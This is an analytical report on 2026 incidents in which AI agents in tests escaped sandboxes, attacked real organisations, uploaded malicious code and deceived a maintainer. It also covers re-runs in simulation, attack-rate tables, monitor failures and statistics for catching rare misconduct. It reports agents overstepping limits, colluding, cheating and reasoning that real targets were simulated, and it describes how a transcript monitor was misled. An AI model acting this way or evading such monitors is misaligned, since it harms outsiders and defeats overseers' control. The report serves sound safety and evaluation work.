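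In *What Happened*, the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi) harshly criticizes OpenAI's decision to carry on even after the crash. Willison cites a more sympathetic explanation from the blogger Martin Alderson, who points out that a developer may be running a huge number of benchmarks on many versions of a model at once, which makes a few misbehaving agents easy to miss. The scale of testing helps explain why nobody spotted the first notes in May, but it does less to excuse the decision of 27 June, because staff had already found the agents by then. OpenAI accepts in its report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

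### Configuration errors or new conduct

Many of these incidents began with human error. The open connections in Irregular's tests affected models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a model has been told it is in a simulation and then finds a company with the right name, it has some reason to treat that company as its target. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think no solution existed within the rules.

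Some experts saw the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a failure of safeguards. In comments published by Scimex, one argued that the agent was pursuing a task people had given it, with some restrictions removed, and had not developed a motive of its own. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believed that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks with the right scaffold. He called the attack "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

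Configuration explains much less of OpenAI's case than of Anthropic's. OpenAI had not left internet access on, so the agents had to find previously unknown flaws to reach it. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, they found another way out within about two days. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. At AISI, agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

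Models that came across an open connection behaved differently from one another, which is also hard to explain by configuration alone. Gemini stopped each time it established that a company was real, while Opus 4.7 continued even though it knew its target was real. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

Those models had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. AISI's comparison is cleaner because it ran its models on the same two ranges. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance if the runs were independent. Some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't entirely independent, but the figures still suggest that the choice of model mattered.

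Anthropic has moved away from explaining its incidents as configuration errors. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that the systems it attacked were simulated. After a longer investigation, which included re-running parts of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. This removes the main support for the view that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, at least for Mythos 5. Misunderstanding is still a fair description of part of what went wrong with Opus 4.7, which was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that an attack was unauthorised.

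Sources disagree about how new the conduct was. AISI called the behaviour it saw "possible, sustained, and new", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that people were playing down the first publicly known attack of its kind. Anthropic, however, sees more severe versions of known faults, noting that earlier models had reasoned their way into price-fixing and searched for users' credentials. Models have cheated on tests before, but the cooperation of hundreds of agents on a real attack seems to be new, as does an agent's sustained effort to deceive particular people over a test.

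Configuration probably largely determined whether agents could reach real organisations, while the models' own tendencies affected what they did there. Even if configuration explains the access, the incidents offer little reassurance about detection, because Anthropic's models had open internet access in some tests as early as January and Anthropic learned of it in July.

### What earlier tests had shown

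Capability tests had already indicated that models could do such things. By early May, AISI had seen two models complete a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish. In its first account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cited AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that such models could sustain long, complex attacks, and concluded that this ability carried over to real systems.

Tests of propensity had done much worse. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment of this severity. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the rules. AISI's December 2025 review had found no spontaneous attempts at replication, but the agents in these incidents were not trying to replicate. They took accounts and credentials while trying to finish a task.

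In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. That same month, agents were using OpenAI's message board, and OpenAI's staff decided not to stop them. METR's finding about the model was a useful warning, but its confidence in OpenAI's monitoring now looks too high.

The standard autonomy tests, such as RepliBench and METR's time horizons, also measure one agent at a time, working with its own budget. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. An evaluator could have measured each agent accurately and still underestimated what the agents could do together.

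Most of the serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. This is partly expected, because testers switch off the filters that would otherwise stop a model and tell it to break into systems. But people also looked there first, and Anthropic's original search covered only cybersecurity evaluations. Its much larger search also covered other tests and training and found nothing else as severe, so the concentration is probably real to some extent.

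Less severe cases have appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's message board started with a spreadsheet and a protein file, and its agents wrote on wikis while doing web research. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents filled in the visa forms after practice environments failed to load. If that is right, these agents, like many of those on ExploitGym and some of those at AISI, could not do the task as its designers intended, or believed that they could not.

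Careful evaluators remove broken and impossible tasks because they distort measurements of capability. In 2026, however, these tasks were among the situations in which agents most often sought resources that nobody had given them. An autonomy test made up only of solvable tasks would have given the agents less reason to do so.

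## Re-running the incidents in simulation

Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI in a single run, which could have been a fluke or the model's usual response to such a situation. To find out, Anthropic and AISI put models back in the same position many times, in simulations with no connection to real systems.

### How a re-run works

One method is *resampling*. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident at a chosen action and let the model continue from there. The transcript is the model's only record of the run, so it continues as though the earlier part had just happened. Another model simulates the computer by generating the output of each command. The researchers can change one thing in the transcript, such as a line showing a genuine security certificate, and count how often the model still takes the harmful action. If the rate changes by more than chance would explain,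 the edit caused the change.

The drawback is that the model takes over a run in which the misconduct may already have started, and it may just continue it. Researchers therefore also build new scenarios that resemble the incident. Anthropic and AISI both did this with versions of Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model invents the environment during the run. But an auditor can make mistakes that reveal that the environment is simulated. Anthropic's auditor also tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably inflates the measured rates of such behaviour.

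### What it took to stop each model

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a fake one. It showed each piece of output from the PyPI run separately to different copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the output to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system after only 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of re-runs, and in about 88 per cent when Anthropic added signs of the real internet. It went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, but in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated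 way to upload the package.

A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task worked best when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder was three turns old. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end, although models may give more weight to standing instructions than to a passing message.

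Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already accepted that its target was a real company, so it engaged with the target in about two-thirds of re-runs whether or not it saw a registration record showing an established business. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was read-only. A direct note from the operator stopped the engagement completely. An evaluator who tested only whether Opus 4.7 noticed that its target was real would have missed the fault, which was that the model assumed it had permission.

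The internal research model looked the best of the three because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs, which suggests that the original outcome was at least partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions were correlated, it might never have stopped. When Anthropic gave the same model a command for reporting that the exercise was broken, and promised no penalty for using it, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

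### Models that said it would do harm and did it anyway

AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, let researchers compare what models say with what they do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted its code to the project's maintainer. They edited the *compaction summary*, the notes a model writes for itself when a long run no longer fits in its context. They first replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise.

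Ten models each did 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification from none to 16. The models continued the attack in 42 per cent of runs, counting preparation as well as completed attacks. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered in most of these runs that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 of the original runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

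Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared most closely, six showed the same gap between answers and actions: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. These six frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

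This weakens any test that relies on asking a model what it would do. Most of these models would have done well on a questionnaire about hacking strangers. They may not have been lying, since a model focused on a hard task may never consider the question an interviewer would ask. Between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its arguments were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. The longer an attack lasted, the more often Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, and new evidence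 does not explain this increase. The researchers had Opus 5 assess what the model had seen in 25 of these runs, and Opus 5 judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

### How often it happens in new scenarios

Anthropic and AISI also ran larger tests in which models started on new scenarios. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took even one action such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In Anthropic's sandbox scenario, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. AISI used 100 hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

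| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: tried to leave sandbox | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% of 200 runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% of 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% of 500 |
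| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% of 300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% of 300 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% of 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% of 300 |

Mythos 5's conduct was clearly not due to chance, and it also occurred outside hacking exercises. The table is much less useful for judging how dangerous any other model is. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 per cent of Anthropic's runs but attempted the final step of an attack in only 1 per cent of AISI's. The results differ partly because Anthropic counted earlier steps, such as creating a false identity, and its auditor was trying to provoke them. A developer could make the same model look alarming or nearly harmless by choosing which measure to report.

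Some of the low attack rates may also reflect a lack of skill. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models stopped short of an attack. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and even Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might well have attacked. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 per cent rate is probably too low.

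Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its released models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for higher scores attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating during training can make such attacks more likely, though Anthropic did not test the OpenAI models that had carried out the real attack.

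GPT-6 Astra's conduct depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested it for AISI before its release (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). It took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had most provoked such behaviour. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49.

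In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the automatic reply from AISI's standard testing software, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better than not asking, but here the automatic reply gave the model something it could use as an excuse.

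### With the production set-up

AISI and Anthropic ran these replications with the models' hacking filters switched off, which affects the rates considerably. OpenAI found that its production set-up, the one customers use, reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

A test without the production set-up can therefore greatly overstate the danger from an ordinary customer's session. Suppose a model compromised infrastructure in 30 per cent of runs without the set-up, and the set-up reduced that rate a hundredfold, to 0.3 per cent. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs without a compromise to confirm the lower rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, there would still be about 300 compromises in 100,000 comparable runs.

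But the incidents of 2026 happened in tests and training, where developers had left the protections off. The 30 per cent rate is the relevant one for those settings, and for cases where someone steals the weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers need both figures, and a good result with the production set-up does not justify relaxing containment for tests that run without it.

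### What monitors would have caught

Anthropic also ran its monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents, and most of the monitors would have caught most of the incidents. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three, and new monitors built to stop sandbox escapes reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that checks an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three.

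The exception was the most serious case, the Mythos 5 run. A monitor that reviews full transcripts afterwards, including the chain of thought, would probably have missed it because the monitor accepted the model's stated belief that nothing was real. It flagged far more of the run when the researchers showed it only the actions and their results. This fits OpenAI's experiment with Astra, in which a monitor that could see the model's actions caught attacks that a monitor reading only the reasoning missed. The chain of thought is still useful. The transcript monitor caught the internal research model's incident largely because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

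These results make the monitors look somewhat better than they are. Anthropic built the escape monitors after the incidents, so it knew what to look for. The customer filters react to hacking of any kind, so they would have stopped the exercises almost at once, and Anthropic switches them off in cybersecurity tests for that reason. A monitor suited to such tests has to let a model attack its assigned target but stop it from attacking anyone else. The coding product's monitor had trouble with this distinction and let most of the internal model's actions through, perhaps because the run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

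### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic says its audits failed to warn of misalignment this severe mainly because they had not tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution. Both conditions matter, because a model has a fair excuse to continue when the signs are clearly fake, even Mythos 5 stopped when they were unambiguously real, and a model with a permitted route to the answer has less reason to look for another.

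The gap in testing probably went beyond a single case. In the sandbox scenario, which involved no hacking exercise, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 per cent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56 per cent. Both are older than Mythos 5, so a test that gave models ordinary work with no legitimate way to finish it might have exposed the tendency earlier. The length of the incident runs, which involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, may also have contributed. Anthropic is now adapting its audits to cover runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents.

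The audits did pick up a faint signal. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not complete them. Training for the second penalised unnecessary questions and left out the exercises, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

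An average over many scenarios can easily hide a fault like this. If a model's rate of severe misconduct rises from 20 to 80 per cent in one scenario out of a hundred and stays the same in the others, the average rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which an auditor would reasonably take for noise.

### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that the Claude models released after it did better, but they differ over the reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

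Anthropic's best evidence that training helps comes from an experiment in which it continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions came from the same starting point, so the difference in training probably caused the difference in scores. However, the scores came from simulations, and the exercises might also teach a model to recognize alignment tests.

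Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether training helped. Across their 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The later Claude models wrote this much more often, and models that suspected a test generally did not attack.

Suspicion can also make harmful behavior more likely, if the model suspects that its target is fake. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking scenario, the model believed something was fake, and it was right, since the whole scenario was a simulation. A model can have both kinds of suspicion in the same run.

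Replaying the real transcripts partly avoids the problem of models recognising a test, because much of what the model reads in them came from the real internet. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at the decisive points of three incidents, and the model declined to take the next harmful step about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The models originally involved declined between almost never and 23 per cent of the time. Opus 5 always declined in one transcript, did so about half the time in another and almost never in the third. This evidence is limited because each replay covered a single turn and began with another model's misconduct, but it suggests that recognising a test does not fully explain Mythos 5.1's improvement. Anthropic did not report the same replay for Opus 5.5, whose clean record in AISI's scenarios is the hardest to interpret.

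Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model wrote that nothing was real. Models have wrongly said the same about real people and systems, so the statement is a poor excuse. By this standard, Astra's 32 per cent counts against it, although it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its rate against real targets could be much lower, but an evaluator who discarded those runs would be accepting the justification that Mythos 5 gave while attacking a real maintainer.

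## Measurements that would make detection more reliable

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of 43 runs. If AISI had stopped after ten runs, it would have had about a 10 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.79^10). That figure is uncertain, because nine cases in 43 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. At 11 per cent, ten runs would miss the behaviour about 30 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 was also an extreme case, and rarer behaviour takes many more runs to find.

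### How many clean runs are enough

If a model misbehaves in each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When this limit is low, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

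| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $130 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 | $1,300 |
| 43 | 7% | $430 | $5,600 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,000 | $39,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $390,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $300,000 | $3.9 million |

The lower price is the average cost of an attempt in AISI's hacking experiments, and the higher one is the average cost of a run in Li and colleagues' study of research tasks. A large developer could afford the bottom row, but it would have to pay again for every new model, and someone would have to check 30,000 records for misconduct.

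A failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 may still be too high for a model in wide use. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) point out that if more than a billion people ran agents at once, even a rate of one in a billion could produce many failures.

Evaluators can save money by concentrating runs where they are most uncertain. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The choice of stopping rule matters a great deal for rare behaviour, because an estimate of zero looks stable from the first few runs. An evaluator should therefore stop only when the upper limit on the estimated rate is low enough.

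### Runs that are too alike

The table assumes independent runs, but evaluators usually repeat a limited number of scenarios. For example, an evaluator might run each of 20 scenarios 50 times and get 1,000 clean runs. If the runs were independent, the highest plausible rate would be 0.3 per cent. If the scenario entirely determined what the model did, repeating it would add no information, and the highest plausible rate would be 14 per cent, the same as for 20 runs.

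Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 170 independent runs, and the limit is roughly 1.8 per cent. Running 100 scenarios five times each, about the size of AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, would take half as many runs but be equivalent to about 360 independent ones, lowering the limit to 0.8 per cent. But somebody has to write each new scenario and check that it works, while repeats need only computing power.

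More runs can't make up for a test that leaves out or rarely includes the situations in which a model misbehaves. For example, a model might misbehave 20 per cent of the time when it lacks a file it needs, and never otherwise. If the file is missing in one test run out of a thousand but in one real job out of twenty, the model will misbehave in 0.02 per cent of test runs and 1 per cent of real jobs. An evaluator who measured the test rate perfectly and assumed it held for real jobs would underestimate the real rate by a factor of 50.

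### Predicting rare behaviour from fewer runs

A test in which the model doesn't misbehave is more informative if the evaluator knows how likely it was to misbehave. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this as the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. Two prompts may both produce harmless answers when tried once, even if one produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a million.

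Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose that, in a test, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on their model it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about −2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The evaluator would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even though no prompt in the test came close to that rate. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

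When forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the misuse experiments, about a third of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low, which is dangerous because low forecasts understate the risk.

The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or move its own weights elsewhere. They had the model write 100,000 sets of instructions giving it different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions under those instructions. They based the forecasts only on samples in which no instructions had led the model to prefer the bad option. The forecast frequencies were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method.

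A factor of 11 is good enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. But choosing an option in a quiz is very different from acting on it over several hours, and the method assumes that later prompts resemble those in the test. The method also takes little compute only when the evaluator can read the probability of an answer directly from the model. With an agent, the evaluator would have to repeat whole runs, or restart them many times just before an opportunity to misbehave, as Anthropic and AISI did when they replayed their incidents.

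*Importance sampling* instead makes the behaviour common and then corrects for the change. Yang and colleagues alter a model's weights until it often shows that behaviour, then weight each case by how much less likely the original model was to produce the same text. If the altered model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, and each of those runs was a million times less likely in the original, the original's rate is one in ten million.

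For events rarer than that, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in one set of experiments, even after counting the computation needed to alter the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller gain on harmful requests, where 1,000 samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 plain samples.

Yang and colleagues tested the method only on small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on events that a program could check, such as whether certain tokens appeared. Long runs are harder because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token. If each ratio were off by 1 per cent in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run can contain millions. The method also requires access to the weights, which few outside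 evaluators get. For now, it is a promising way to study single decisions by open-weight models, but evaluators of frontier agents still have to rely mostly on running the agent many times.

### The whole chain in a closed economy

Most component tests don't show how often an agent could use a small sum of money to get a copy of itself running. An evaluator could measure this directly on an isolated network with a simulated bank, job market, cloud provider and identity check. The agent would start with a small budget and pay rent for any machine it used.

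Parts of such a test exist, but no published test seems to combine them. RepliBench has simulated cloud services and an identity check, Vending-Bench has suppliers and a bank balance, and the Palisade experiments end with a working copy.

One advantage would be that mistakes have consequences. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing an identity check on each try would have a 65 per cent chance of getting through within ten tries. If the simulated bank blocked it after three failures, that chance would fall to 27 per cent.

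The evaluator could also switch barriers on and off. If a model completed the chain in 40 per cent of runs without the identity check and in 2 per cent with it, the check would be the main reason it failed, and a better image generator or a careless provider could remove that protection. If it completed the chain in 2 per cent of runs either way, the main obstacle would be the model's own limited ability, which is more reassuring.

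Most of the cost would be in building the simulated economy and updating it as real banks and cloud companies change their defences. The strongest objection is that a simulated bank's checks are only as strict as its designers make them, so the success rate could not be used to predict how often an agent would succeed in the real world. Comparisons between models or between barriers would be more reliable. The economy would also need computers and accounts worth stealing, because an agent that can't earn money might steal it.

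Scoring these runs would be difficult because a program can check a bank balance but not whether the agent cheated a customer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by an international network of government institutes, tested in nine languages how well models judge agents' behaviour in cases of fraud and leaked information. People then annotated the same runs, but they could consult the models' verdicts, which may have brought the two sets of judgements closer together. A test of automated judges would be more convincing if people annotated the runs without seeing the models' verdicts.

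### Tasks with no permitted solution

Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were stuck on tasks that they could not complete within the rules, or thought they could not. Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

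Evaluators can easily make an impossible task by removing a file or permission that an ordinary task requires. Confirming that a very difficult task is impossible is harder. Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of ExploitGym's tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model, but that doesn't prove they have no solution. A test that punished a model for finding one would be unfair.

A model that gave up on everything would get a perfect score on impossible tasks. Anthropic removed similar exercises from Mythos 5's training partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Evaluators therefore need to include difficult but solvable tasks and count how often the model abandons them. They also need to let some runs last as long as those in Anthropic's incidents, because a 20-minute test might end before the model resorted to breaking the rules.

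Because OpenAI uses such tasks in training, a model may learn to stop when given a broken spreadsheet without learning to respect limits in general. Testers should therefore keep some kinds of impossible task out of training.

AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. These checks are right for measuring capability, but evaluators could keep impossible tasks in a separate set to measure propensity.

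### Replaying real work

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers build test sets from past use of their models or from small trial releases, so that the tests resemble what the model will face. OpenAI did something similar when it had GPT-6 Astra take over 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. Astra received 34 serious flags. If each came from a different task, the rate was about one in 1,600, and a 1,000-task test would have had a 53 per cent chance of producing no serious flags.

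Developers already have records of past sessions, so much of the work is in simulating the tools and protecting the privacy of the people whose sessions they replay. Models are still more likely to suspect a test in a replay than in the original session, though less likely than in an obvious test.

However, replaying past sessions is a poor guide to new uses, because people give agents larger jobs as models improve and criminals adjust their requests to whatever works. Ordinary coding also gives an agent few chances to obtain money or accounts, so a replay that finds no misbehavior is weak evidence that the model wouldn't acquire resources if it could. An evaluator could make the replay more informative by leaving a working password for a simulated service in some of the sessions and counting how often the model uses it.

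Anthropic has published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, so outside researchers can now replay a real incident and check Anthropic's conclusions. But developers may train later models on text that includes the transcript, and a model that recognised it would be a poor subject for a replay.

### Measuring containment

Developers could publish three measures of how well they notice misconduct: how long they take to detect it, the share of runs they monitor, and the share of planted misconduct they catch. To plant misconduct, a tester has an agent break the rules in a safe environment without telling the staff on duty.

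The share of runs monitored is the easiest to measure, but it can mislead. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was monitoring the chain of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in a large majority of its internal use of coding agents, but it was not monitoring the evaluations in which the incident happened. An overall percentage would have looked good while hiding the lack of monitoring in those evaluations. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

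Planted misconduct gives a fairer measure of the detection lag than real incidents do, because the tester knows when the misconduct began and can count the cases that nobody found. Investigators can calculate the lag for a real incident only if somebody eventually notices it, so the average leaves out the worst failures. Planted cases also let the tester estimate how many real ones went unnoticed. If a developer catches 60 per cent of planted cases and has found six real ones, there were probably about ten real cases in total, provided the planted cases were as easy to notice as the real ones.

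Estimating even a high detection rate precisely would take a fair number of trials. If staff noticed 45 of 50 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent.

Several organisations have begun work of this kind. An AISI team tries to evade the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The agents looked for ways out of the simulated computers, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and give agents only short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's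 built-in safeguards.

The main weakness of planted misconduct is that testers can plant only what they can imagine. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour, so the result does not show how they would handle something unfamiliar. OpenAI also does not report how long after the agents' first out-of-scope action the alert would have come, which would be more useful for comparing its monitoring with anyone else's.

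An agent that has wrongly concluded that its actions are harmless may also be harder to catch than one instructed to misbehave. Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that nothing in the run was real. Testers should therefore include replays of such cases among the test cases they plant.

A good score may not hold for later models, either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Developers would need to repeat these measurements with each new model.

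### When to stop a run

Detecting a problem helps only if somebody acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause a run if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the system had rated the alert in June's ExploitGym run as severe, this rule would have required the staff who let the run continue to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

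The burden on staff depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs a day and one of them contains severe misconduct. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of such cases but also raises a severe alarm on one in every 10,000 other runs, staff will get about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false. Staff who answer that many false alarms may begin to dismiss them out of habit. The developer could check for this by having someone else review a sample of the dismissed alarms, and by planting a few that staff should not dismiss.

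OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger automatic shutdowns. This would remove the half-hour wait, but every false alarm about a severe problem would also interrupt work.

### Realism and safety

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed its test design. AISI then resumed most of its testing, and described the changes as a first phase. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default in its simulated networks.

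Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes, because AISI's security team noticed the July activity only about three days after it began. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough.

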